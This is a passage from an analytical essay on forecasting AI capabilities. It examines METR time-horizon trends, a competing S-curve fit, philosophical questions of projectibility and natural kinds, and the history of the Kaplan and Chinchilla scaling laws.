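Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) make the strongest claim that growth is already slowing, in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a preprint from the University of Pennsylvania. They fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons on the old tasks for fifteen models that were the best of their time, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection, where growth starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27.37, against 339.93 for METR's exponential. Taking square roots gives typical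 errors of about 5 and 18 minutes.

A penalty for one extra parameter is far too small to offset a gap like that, but the gap comes largely from measuring errors in minutes. Suppose a curve gives GPT-2 a horizon of two minutes when the measured value is two seconds. It is wrong by a factor of 60 but adds only about 4 to the sum of squared errors. A curve that is wrong by 10% about GPT-5's 138 minutes adds about 190. When errors are measured in minutes, therefore, the last few models determine which curve fits best, and the first several years of data have little effect. When they are measured in logarithms, the GPT-2 error adds roughly 1,800 times as much as the GPT-5 error.

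METR fitted its exponential to minimize errors in logarithms, while Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve to minimize errors in minutes and then scored both curves in minutes. They acknowledge that this comparison isn't fair, and that they tested the curves on the same data they had fitted them to because there were too few models to hold any back. A plain exponential fitted in minutes would have been a better comparison for the S-curve, but they didn't include one.

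So accuracy, like simplicity, depends on the units, and a reason to prefer logarithms shouldn't assume exponential growth in advance. The research group Epoch AI takes logarithms of METR's horizons before testing whether progress has accelerated, because this makes progress approximately linear. That is convenient, but it can't count as evidence for a straight line.

METR's error ranges give a better reason. On the old tasks, the interval for GPT-4 ran from 2.5 to 10.3 minutes around an estimate of 5.4, and the interval for GPT-5 from 68 to 281 around 138. Both extend by about a factor of two in each direction, although the second is 27 times as wide in minutes. Measurements whose uncertainty grows in proportion to their size should be compared by ratio, even if horizons were growing linearly.

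A typical error of 5 minutes means little when, by the same intervals, GPT-5's horizon could plausibly have been 70 minutes lower or 140 minutes higher. Comparisons between models are more precise than the intervals suggest, because the models attempt largely the same tasks and so share some of this uncertainty, but they are not precise to within 5 minutes. In January, one of the original paper's main authors wrote for METR (2026) that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

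### The ceiling and the models that passed it

Ge and colleagues' S-curve has the form h = γσ(x), where γ is the ceiling, x increases steadily with the release date, and σ rises from 0 to 1. At the inflection, x is 0 and σ is one half, so anyone who accepts a date for the inflection must also accept a ceiling of twice the horizon at that date.

METR estimated 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 for Grok 4, released in July, so the curve passes through roughly 100 minutes at its inflection on 6 June and levels off at roughly 200. In December 2025, two months before the preprint appeared, METR estimated 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same older tasks. The interval for that estimate ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so the estimate was evidence against the ceiling but did not refute it.

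Later models have estimates only on the new tasks, so the ceiling needs adjusting before they can be compared with it. The new tasks raised the estimate for o3 by 29%, for GPT-5 by 55% and for Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%. Raising the ceiling by the largest of these gives about 5 hours 10 minutes. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is 11 hours 59 minutes, more than twice as much. Some of METR's tasks are public, and a model might have seen them in training, although Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. Without those tasks, the estimate falls to 7 hours 11 minutes, still above the ceiling. The estimate for Claude Mythos Preview is 16 hours or more, at least three times the ceiling.

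Any one of these estimates could be wrong by a factor of two. But a five-hour ceiling could be right only if all of them were wrong in the same direction, and Claude Mythos Preview's by more than a factor of three. We can reasonably consider this particular S-curve refuted. *Position*, a version of the paper for ICML 2026, still claims that the inflection has passed.

None of this rules out an S-curve with a higher ceiling. At a horizon of 16 hours, an S-curve with a ceiling of one working month is only about 10% below the matching exponential, and METR can't measure a gap that small. On its page, METR calls the S-curve a poor fit because there is no sign of a slowdown, but that reason applies only to S-curves that bend early. METR's better reason is that when all the data come from the early part of an S-curve, small changes in the data produce very different ceilings, so a fit can't locate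 the ceiling.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with two S-curves, one for an AI system's basic ability and one for reasoning, the trained habit of working through a problem in steps before answering. The predicted horizon is roughly the product of the two. They proved that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows roughly exponentially until the last inflection and then levels off. In their fit, basic ability passed its inflection in November 2024, and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. The fitted curve stays close to METR's original exponential until about July 2026, so it also predicted horizons that were too short for the systems released in early 2026.

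Someone who expects a plateau can revise their model by moving the second inflection later or adding a third S-curve for the next breakthrough. Someone who expects exponential growth has also had to revise theirs, by letting the doubling time shorten around 2024. Scorzato's method adds up the revisions on each side. The exponential with a change of speed has four parameters and the model with two S-curves has six, which favours the exponential. But this count doesn't show whether researchers will find another improvement as large as reasoning. Ge and colleagues think the forecast depends on this question, and that only knowledge of the field can answer it.

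## Choosing the quantity to measure

Before fitting a curve, a forecaster has to decide what to plot. Goodman's riddle is about that decision. Loss and adjusted loss describe the same training runs, just as green and grue describe the same stones. Many philosophers answer that only descriptions that match real divisions in the world can be projected. If they are right, a forecaster should check whether "the length of software task that an AI system completes half the time" matches a real division before asking whether it grows exponentially.

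### Natural kinds

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), a kind is natural if it reflects the structure of the world rather than the interests of the people sorting things. The chemical elements are the usual example. Every atom of copper has 29 protons, and that number largely determines how copper conducts, melts and reacts, so a chemist who tests a few samples learns about copper in general. Jade is not a natural kind, because the name covers two similar-looking minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Someone who measures the melting point of jadeite learns nothing about that of nephrite.

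Quine (1969) applied this idea to the emeralds in "Natural Kinds". We expect the next emerald to be green because two green emeralds are more alike than two grue ones would be if only one of them were green. Green emeralds form a kind, and a property is projectible if all the members of a kind have it and nothing else does. Quine saw that this shifts the difficulty to similarity, whose scientific standing he thought dubious. He thought evolution had given us a sense of similarity that mostly works, and that science improves on it, as when chemists sort substances by structure instead of colour.

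Our inherited sense of similarity is a poor guide to machine learning. Two tasks seem alike to us if each takes a person an hour, but they may have nothing else in common that affects whether an AI system succeeds.

Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, gave an account that depends less on how things strike us. Many useful kinds have no single defining feature. The members of a biological species share a cluster of features in anatomy, physiology and behaviour, though some members lack some of them. The species is a kind because certain mechanisms hold the cluster together. In sexually reproducing species, the main mechanism is interbreeding, which keeps spreading the same genes through the population. Someone who finds that fifty American robins lay blue eggs can expect the same of the next robin because interbreeding links them all. If part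 of the population stops breeding with the rest, that reason weakens. The mechanism therefore gives a reason to project a regularity and limits how far it can be projected.

Boyd contrasted genes, whose definition biologists have to fit to the causes at work in cells, with fish forks, which people can define more or less as they like. People who design an AI test choose its tasks, scoring rule and units almost as freely. Only experiments can show whether the resulting score tracks a cause of success on other tasks.

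### Learning the kinds by induction

Scientists learned by induction that copper is a natural kind and jade is not. If good inductions require natural kinds, and we can identify natural kinds only by induction, this answer to Goodman seems circular.

Hatef (2024), in *Projectibility and Science*, considers a reply based on the work of the philosopher Hilary Kornblith. Scientists often generalize from tiny samples. Robert Millikan, for example, measured the charge of the electron on a fairly small number of oil drops and drew a conclusion about all electrons. Kornblith held that one sample is enough when a population is uniform, as copper is in conducting electricity. Hatef thinks this explains why such inferences succeed but doesn't remove the circularity, because the rule applies only to uniform populations, and identifying them already requires knowledge of kinds.

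Hatef's own solution is to defend the reality of scientific kinds with philosophical arguments instead of scientific methods. Physicists invented the concept of a quark, but quarks, unlike money, would still exist if everyone forgot the concept. He accepts that this defense works only if the arguments for realism don't rest on induction. One of the best-known arguments is that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were badly wrong, but it is hard to see why anyone should believe that without some experience of how successful theories turn out.

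Boyd denies that anyone can justify a principle of inductive inference without relying on experience, so scientists can only use what they have already learned to judge what to project next, and revise both their knowledge and those judgments as they go. This would not satisfy Hume, but it is a better response to Goodman's narrower question.

An old induction can help us judge a new one if the two rest on different evidence. Mineralogists classify emeralds by their chemistry and crystal structure, so the classification doesn't depend on how many green emeralds anyone has counted. A capability trend likewise needs evidence, independent of the trend, that the plotted quantity tracks something real. Points falling near a straight line aren't enough, because an invented quantity such as adjusted loss can also produce them.

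### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, collected tasks on which small language models scored no better than chance and larger ones did well. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until they reached 13 billion parameters.

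Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how answers are scored. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and mistakes at different tokens are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting one token right | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
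|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting all ten right | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

As the chance per token rises from 0.50 to 0.80, the score rises from almost zero to only 0.11. A test with 100 questions would probably record no correct answers from a model at 0.50, so it would not show the model's early progress. The score then rises to 0.90 while the chance per token increases by less than a quarter.

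When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored models' answers by how many tokens were wrong, the models' improvement looked much less sudden. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, they found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. They also made abilities seem to emerge in image-processing networks by scoring them with a rule of this type.

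The tenth power assumes that a long answer is right only if every part of it is right. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, tested a version of this idea on 3,840 attempts at 50 problems that combine mathematics with programming. If each unit of work has the same chance of a fatal mistake, the success rate should fall exponentially with the time people take to solve a problem. Holmes and Schmitt sorted the problems into bins by human time, and for the 22 AI configurations with the best coverage, the exponential accounted for a median of 92% of the variation between bins. They call this moderate support, which seems right, because averaging within bins hides differences between individual problems, and many of these problems depend more on one good idea than on a long series of correct steps.

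Some jumps still appear when the score is smoother. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models of different sizes by their loss instead of their number of parameters. On several tests the models stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold and then improved, even when the score was the probability given to the right answer. Jumps can also occur in the loss itself. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic found that language models learn to continue repeated sequences during a short period early in training, which leaves a visible bump in the loss curve. So Schaeffer and colleagues were right about many of the original examples, but their argument does not show that every ability develops gradually. The warning about abrupt capabilities in the 2026 International AI Safety Report still stands.

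A smooth score can't simply replace an all-or-nothing one. An attacker who needs ten correct steps in a row gains nothing from nine, and Wei made much the same point about arithmetic, where one wrong digit makes the answer wrong. A developer can project the smooth score and then convert the result into the all-or-nothing one, but the conversion magnifies errors. If the forecast success rate is 99% per step and the true rate is 95%, the forecast chance of completing a hundred steps is 37%, while the true chance is 0.6%.

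### From pass and fail to a time horizon

Measuring a time horizon also means converting a list of passes and failures into hours of human work. Each of METR's 228 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, has written instructions and a program that scores the result. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR measures the length of these tasks. Skilled people make timed attempts at each task, typically about four per task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times (two hours for times of one hour and four hours). For the 29% of tasks without a usable measurement, METR uses an expert's estimate.

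An AI system then attempts each task, usually eight times. METR ignores how long it takes and records only whether it passed. The next step is to fit a curve for the probability p of success on a task that takes people a time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The 50% time horizon is h, because p is one half when t equals h. β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the system succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Each quadrupling of length divides the odds of success by four, from 4:1 to 1:1 to 1:4. As a function of the logarithm of task length, p is a logistic curve.

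METR chooses the h and β that make the system's actual passes and failures most probable. The tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks, and METR gives each task in a large family less weight so that no family dominates. To get an error range, it repeats the calculation on random resamples of the families, tasks and attempts. It then plots h against the system's release date.

In March 2026 METR tested how far the results depend on these choices. One problem is that the formula treats failure on a very short task as almost impossible, but AI systems occasionally fail such tasks. Fitting those failures flattens the whole curve, which raises the 50% horizon for the strongest systems. When METR changed every result for Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the system's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Reasonable alternative curves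 lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

The choice of tasks matters at least as much. Without METR's public tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon drops from about 12 hours to about 7, and almost all of that drop comes from five research-engineering tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of these, which Claude Opus 4.5 had always failed. Most other systems' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%. METR suspects that the change for Claude Opus 4.6 was so large because there are few tasks near the top of the range.

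Human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Some of the tasks that look longest are therefore probably shorter than they appear, which inflates the horizons of the best systems. One correction for this lowered those horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

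These problems affect the level of the trend more than its slope. One of the original paper's authors wrote for METR in January that the task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, so even a consistent error in human times would hardly change the long-run doubling time. A fall from 12 hours to 7 is about three quarters of a doubling, which would delay a forecast by two or three months at recent rates. An error that grows with task length would matter more. Most of the longest tasks have no timed human attempts, so if experts consistently misjudge how long these tasks take, the most recent part of the trend is wrong, and every forecast starts from there. Most of METR's corrections also reduce the horizons of recent systems more than those of older ones, which suggests that growth has been somewhat slower than the headline figures indicate.

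### Why equal multiples of time are not equal gains

In fitting its curve, METR assumes that lengthening a task from 3 minutes to 30 makes it harder for AI systems by as much as lengthening it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both multiply the human time by ten. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption using METR's results for 26 AI systems. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a single flexible curve for all the systems, which can bend but never falls. Like the February analysis on LessWrong, their fuller model gives each AI system an ability and each task a difficulty. It also adds a random term shared by all the tasks in a family.

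They found that difficulty is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rises roughly in a straight line elsewhere. Suppose, for illustration, that difficulty rises by one point with each doubling of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it rises by only 0.3 points in total. A system with a 2-minute horizon that gains 0.3 points of ability then has a 30-minute horizon. Another 0.3 points raises its horizon to 37 minutes, while getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes 3.3 points. On METR's chart, the move from 2 to 30 minutes looks like the largest of these gains.

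To avoid rewarding the curve for its extra parameters, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. Both of their models predicted better than the straight line on all 12 accuracy measures, although for most individual systems the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The improvement came mainly from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, roughly those of GPT-4's era. For the strongest systems, the flexible and straight versions give nearly the same results, so this result matters more for reading the 2023 and 2024 part of the chart than for the latest horizons.

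The test also provides the kind of independent evidence needed in the emerald example. The fitted models don't use release dates, so the findings that human time predicts difficulty, and that it stops doing so at a certain point, don't depend on how smoothly the horizons have grown.

Nguyen and Fithian then plotted ability itself, stretched onto the same scale as METR's horizons. The two series were almost identical, and closer to each other than METR's horizons were to the new estimates in minutes. METR's chart may therefore show steady growth in ability, expressed in units that are slightly wrong between 2 and 30 minutes. This is useful for projecting ability but less so for forecasting in hours, because converting ability to hours requires the difficulty curve, and the suite has no tasks that take people longer than about 30 hours.

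If tasks that take people three months are about as difficult as tasks that take a week, a steady gain in ability would move the horizon across that range very quickly. If difficulty rises unusually steeply over that range, the horizon would stall. On a chart in hours, either case would look like a break in the trend, even though ability had kept growing at the same rate.

### Whether task length marks a kind

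On Boyd's account, tasks of a given length are a kind worth projecting from if some mechanism ties length to difficulty. The most plausible mechanism is that longer tasks have more steps and so more chances to go wrong, as in the tenth-power example. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, offers evidence for this from nine other sets of tests. In video understanding, length is a poor guide to difficulty, as expected if the number of steps is what matters, since a question about a long film may need no more steps than one about a short clip. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If accuracy kept declining that slowly, the model's time horizon would be over 1,000 minutes, a figure of almost no use for judging what it can do. METR also ran a smaller model on 3,000 questions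 for which people had marked the relevant parts of the video, and the length of those parts made almost no difference to its accuracy.

Freelance programming jobs fit the link between length and difficulty less well. Clients should pay roughly for the hours a job takes, so if longer jobs are harder, better-paid ones should be too. But OpenAI's o1 did not do significantly worse on better-paid jobs. Price may be a bad measure of hours. METR offers no explanation, and the result is awkward because the link is supposed to hold in software.

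Even among METR's own tasks, those of the same length are far less uniform than samples of copper. If length alone determined the chance of success, a system's repeated attempts at a task should all succeed or all fail about 60% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian found that they do so 83% of the time. A system with a one-hour horizon therefore nearly always completes some one-hour tasks and nearly always fails others, because the tasks differ in ways that human completion time doesn't measure. This affects how to assess an attacker who can retry. An attacker making eight independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, would succeed at least once 99.6% of the time, but retrying helps less when attempts tend to have the same outcome.

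"Capability" with no further description is more like "jade", which names two different minerals. METR's methods give horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software, although the two horizons were growing at similar rates. In January METR put the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, when the best software horizons were several hours. We can't infer from a system's software horizon how long a task it could manage in a laboratory or a kitchen.

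Software tasks may also stop forming a single kind as they get longer. METR's tasks are self-contained, but most work that takes a person months involves other people. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI system matches a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who works alone. METR concludes that there is no right answer, because its suite has no tasks that involve talking to a human. Forecasts that use a 125-year horizon as a threshold extend the trend to lengths at which nobody has settled what a horizon means.

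### What a trend in hours would need

Nguyen and Fithian set five requirements for any scale that expresses AI ability in outside units such as hours. Their analysis addresses only two: the units should predict which tasks are hard for AI systems, and the relation between units and difficulty should be constant along the scale or vary in a known way. They assume the other three: that the tasks represent the real work people care about, that ability and difficulty can each be captured by one number, and that human time means the same thing from task to task and METR has measured it well. The agreement between repeated attempts counts against the second of these assumptions, and METR's noisy human times count against the third.

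These conditions must hold over the whole range of a forecast, but past data can establish them only over the range of the tasks. Human time meets them well for self-contained software tasks that take from seconds to about a day, apart from the flat stretch. A safety argument could use the horizon in that range if it allows for errors of a factor of two. Beyond that range, the developer needs longer tasks with timed human attempts, or a separate reason to think that the relation between time and difficulty continues. Of the three one-year forecasts from Claude Opus 4.5, only the lowest, 19 hours, is within the length of METR's longest task, and it is still beyond what METR can measure reliably.

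## Track record: what the revision of the loss scaling laws shows

Very few forecasts of the time horizon can be checked yet. But researchers have been projecting loss from small training runs to large ones since at least 2017, and some of their projections failed in instructive ways.

Goodman's entrenchment counts how often people have successfully projected a property. A regulator would need a stricter count. A past projection should count only if somebody stated it before the result was known, because anyone can draw a curve through existing points. It should count for more if the result lay far beyond the fitted data, and for more still if a plausible rival curve would have predicted the result incorrectly.

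A good record doesn't solve the grue problem, because a law that matches the curve up to the latest run and levels off just beyond it has the same record. But a record does show how far people have extrapolated successfully. If a curve has held through several extrapolations of a hundredfold each, we can have some confidence in extending it another hundredfold, and much less in extending it a millionfold.

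### The formulas

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained networks at the Chinese company Baidu on successively larger portions of the same data, roughly doubling the portion each time. In every field they tried, the error fell as a power of the amount of data:

| Task | Exponent | Fall in error with ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
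| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | 14% |
| Predicting the next character | 0.094 | 19% |
| Translating German to English | 0.128 | 26% |
| Transcribing speech | 0.30 | 50% |
| Classifying images | 0.31 | 51% |

Within a task, the exponent held steady across network designs. Two different kinds of network for predicting words had almost the same exponent, and a better design moved the whole line down without making it steeper. Between tasks the exponent varied almost fivefold, so a forecaster could reuse it for another network on the same task but not move it from speech to text. Existing theory mostly gave 0.5 or 1, which was wrong for all five tasks.

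When their largest language models had losses above the fitted line, Hestness and colleagues took it as a sign of poor training settings. They searched for better ones, and larger batches and learning rates usually closed much of the gap. This is sensible engineering, but it weakens the record a little, because points above the line can't be evidence against it if they are all attributed to bad tuning.

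Kaplan and colleagues extended the method in 2020 to transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and to model size and compute. With N parameters, D tokens of text and C petaflop-days of compute (one is about 86 billion billion operations), they fitted:

L = (88 trillion / N)^0.076

L = (54 trillion / D)^0.095

L = (310 million / C)^0.050

Each formula applies when the other quantities aren't limiting the model's performance, and the compute formula assumes that the developer divides compute well between model size and training text. The large constants are the values at which the loss would reach 1. They depend on how the text is split into tokens and have no deeper meaning.

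The third formula gives a loss of 2.66 for one petaflop-day and 2.37 for ten. Ten times the compute always cuts the loss by about 11% (a factor of 10^(−0.05), or 0.89). Halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times the compute.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted a single formula with a floor:

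L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The floor of 1.69 represents the unpredictability of text itself. The next term is the loss added because the network is finite, and the last is the loss added because it is trained on a finite amount of text. The formula is usually called the Chinchilla law, after the model built to test it.

### What a floor does to a long extrapolation

If a developer always divides compute in the best way, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks as C^(−0.15) under the Chinchilla formula, because the exponents 0.34 and 0.28 combine as (0.34 × 0.28)/(0.34 + 0.28). A law with no floor and an exponent of 0.05 has the same slope when the loss is about 2.5, so we can start both laws at that loss.

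| Compute | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, no floor | 2.81 | 2.50 | 2.23 | 1.99 | 1.77 | 1.58 |
| Loss, floor of 1.69 | 2.84 | 2.50 | 2.26 | 2.09 | 1.97 | 1.89 |

Between 0.1 and 10 units of compute, the losses given by the laws with and without a floor never differ by more than 0.04. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that changing the random starting point of training moves the loss by about 0.02, so someone with a handful of runs in that range could easily miss the gap. At 10,000 units, the law without a floor gives a loss of 1.58, which is lower than any model could reach if the other law's floor is right.

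Kaplan's team knew that their line had to level off somewhere, but they saw no sign of it in their data.

The floor is also hard to measure. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, partly reconstructed the original data and found that the published formula fit it poorly. Their own fit put the floor near 1.82, about 0.13 above the published value. They also judged the published error ranges far too narrow. The range for the exponent that sets the best model size, for example, is only a thousandth wide. Most of a large model's loss is floor, so an error of 0.13 there affects a long-range forecast of loss more than almost anything else.

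### Two answers to how to spend the compute

The two teams disagreed about how a developer should divide a fixed compute budget between parameters and text. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended about 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the text, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended about 3.2 times as much of each. If C is compute, the best model size grows as C^0.73 in the earlier paper and roughly as C^0.50 in the later one.

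Developers had acted on the earlier answer. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both were trained on about 300 billion tokens. According to the later answer, Gopher was about four times too large for its compute budget and should have been trained on about four times as much text.

The DeepMind team ran two tests. In the smaller test, which had a budget of 10^21 operations, the 2020 rule recommended a model with 4.68 billion parameters and their own rule recommended one with 2.86 billion. They trained a model close to each size, and the one with fewer parameters had the lower loss. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same budget as Gopher. One of their three methods had used budgets only up to 3 × 10^21 operations, so for that method this was an extrapolation to a budget about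 190 times larger. Chinchilla beat Gopher on every part of a large collection of test texts, and scored 67.6% against 60.0% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects.

This is good evidence against the 2020 rule, though it's weaker evidence for the exact replacement. Chinchilla also had a better optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, and slightly different data. The team had no other runs of that size, so the test can't show whether 40 billion parameters would have been better still. Their methods agree where they had data and separate beyond it. Two of them give these amounts of text for a model of each size:

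| Parameters | Tokens, from the best training curves | Tokens, from the fitted formula |
|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 8.0 billion | 9.2 billion |
| 10 billion | 205 billion | 410 billion |
| 1 trillion | 21 trillion | 94 trillion |
| 10 trillion | 216 trillion | 1,426 trillion |

The team also noticed that the best model size departs from a power law at high compute, and warned that they might still be overestimating that size.

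### Why the 2020 rule was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the training schedule. The learning rate sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters, and developers usually lower it towards the end of a run. Kaplan's team used one schedule of about 130 billion tokens for every model and took the loss partway through as the result of a shorter run. The learning rate was still high at that point, so the loss was worse than a run planned to stop there would have reached. This made short runs look worse than they should, especially at small budgets. As a result, the best model for a small budget appeared smaller than it really is, and the best size appeared to grow faster with the budget than it does.

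In 2024, Tomer Porian and colleagues tested this by reproducing the 2020 result on two datasets, then removing suspected errors one at a time. They found that carefully lowering the learning rate was not essential. The gap came from other choices by Kaplan's team, which had not counted the operations in the network's last layer, had used too long a warm-up, and had not retuned the optimizer for each model size. After correcting these, Porian's team got close agreement with the Chinchilla rule.

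The warm-up is the period at the start of a run when the learning rate rises from zero. In the 2020 experiments it lasted 3,000 steps of about half a million tokens each, or about 1.6 billion tokens. The usual rule of thumb from the Chinchilla paper is about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with 50 million parameters should train on about one billion tokens, and a run of that length would have ended before the warm-up did.

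In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song attribute much of the gap to which parameters the 2020 team counted, combined with the small size of that team's models. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary, and the 2020 models stored another for each of the 1,024 positions in a passage. Kaplan's team left both sets of embeddings out of N. This omitted only about 5% of the parameters in their largest model. But in a model with two layers and a width of 128, their formula counts 0.4 million parameters and leaves out 6.6 million, including 6.4 million for the vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

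We can see the effect by assuming that the Chinchilla rule is exactly right, so that training text should grow in proportion to all the parameters, and measuring the exponent as Kaplan's team did. If a developer doubles both the width and the depth of a network, the number of counted parameters increases eightfold.

| Counted parameters | All parameters | Apparent exponent for model size |
|---|---|---|
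| 0.4 million to 3.1 million | 7 million to 16 million | 0.71 |
| 25 million to 201 million | 51 million to 254 million | 0.57 |
| 302 million to 2.4 billion | 355 million to 2.5 billion | 0.51 |

A true exponent of 0.50 looks like 0.71 in the smallest models, close to the published 0.73, and like 0.51 in the largest. An experimenter who worked mostly with small models could fit a power law that describes them well but fails on large ones, although nothing about the networks had changed.

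Kaplan's team left the embeddings out of the parameter count because this made the plot of loss against model size much cleaner, with networks of different depths falling on one line. This choice improved that regularity but damaged another, and a straight line did not reveal the damage.

People still disagree about how much each cause matters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes the error to the use of results from unfinished training runs, which is closer to the original DeepMind explanation than to Porian's. It also reports that others have reproduced the Chinchilla rule and that *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found the rule robust to sizable perturbations. The correct answer was clear before the reason for the mistake was, because anyone with enough compute could train two models and compare them.

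### Why the loss curve survived

Although GPT-3 followed the old rule for dividing compute, its loss was close to what the old curve predicted. Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2020 that their new models continued the trend over about a hundredfold increase in compute, with at most a slight departure from the power law. Kaplan's team had forecast loss well but given poor advice about model size in the same paper.

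The Chinchilla formula shows how both could be true. It predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher, made up of a floor of 1.69, 0.05 for the finite network and 0.25 for the finite text. For Chinchilla, it predicts 1.94, made up of the same floor, 0.08 and 0.16. Correcting a fourfold mistake in model size lowers the predicted loss by less than 3%, because the loss is nearly flat around the best division of compute between model size and text. Kaplan's team had noticed this, and calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the ideal size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss.

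Measurements of loss therefore severely test the curve relating loss to compute, but they barely test the advice about model size. A forecaster who wants to know whether part of a regularity is projectible should ask how much the data would have changed if that part had been wrong. If they would have changed very little, the good fit of the whole regularity is little evidence for that part.

Earlier results could also have raised suspicion about the relation between model size and data. In the language models that Hestness's team trained, the best size grew more slowly than the data, roughly as D^0.7. Kaplan's team noted that their own result ran the other way, with data growing more slowly than model size. Neither result refuted the other, because the teams used different networks and were not optimizing quite the same thing. But the relation had already changed once between settings, while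 the small exponents for loss had stayed similar.

The 2020 paper also contradicted itself. If developers followed its advice, the amount of training text would grow only as about C^0.26, so under the formula for data the loss could fall only as about C^(−0.03). Under the formula for compute, it would fall as C^(−0.05). The two lines cross at a loss of about 1.7 and around 10,000 petaflop-days, give or take a factor of ten. Kaplan's team concluded that their laws must fail by that point and conjectured that it might mark the limit of what anyone can learn from text.

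If compute C is divided between model size and text as Chinchilla recommends, the amount of text grows as C^0.5. The formula for data then gives a loss that falls as C^(−0.05), so most of the contradiction disappears. This suggests that the contradiction came largely from the advice about model size, though the result is easy to see in hindsight and the exponents come from different experiments.

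Later developers have also departed from the Chinchilla rule, but on purpose. The survey lists Meta's LLaMA-3 8B, which trained on about 1,875 tokens per parameter instead of 20. The rule minimizes loss for a given amount of training compute and ignores the compute needed to run the model. The published formula gives a loss of 1.95 for 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, almost the same as Chinchilla's. Training the smaller model takes about 20% more compute than training Chinchilla, but running it takes about a ninth as much. The formula may not be accurate so far from the runs it was based on, and Meta's text and tokens were different.

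All the runs behind the formula also trained for less than one full pass over the data. Hoffmann and colleagues found nearly the same division for ordinary web text and for computer code, but claimed this only for models that don't repeat training text. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, warn more generally that limits on data, parameters or compute break the assumptions of the idealized scaling regime. A developer who runs short of new text and repeats old text is outside the range where the Chinchilla rule has a track record.

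Two networks can have the same number of parameters and still not belong to the same kind when projecting a scaling law. Rosenfeld (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning*, fitted a law to networks of different sizes and then adapted it to pruned networks, which have had many connections deleted after training. The adapted law fitted these networks noticeably worse than a law designed for pruning.

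### GPT-4's loss, forecast from much smaller runs

The best-known advance prediction comes from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023). OpenAI trained a series of small models by the same method as GPT-4 and measured their final losses on its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training text. It then fitted a power law with a floor to those losses and extended the curve to GPT-4's compute. Although the models in the fit used at most one ten-thousandth as much compute as GPT-4, GPT-4's loss fell almost exactly on the curve.

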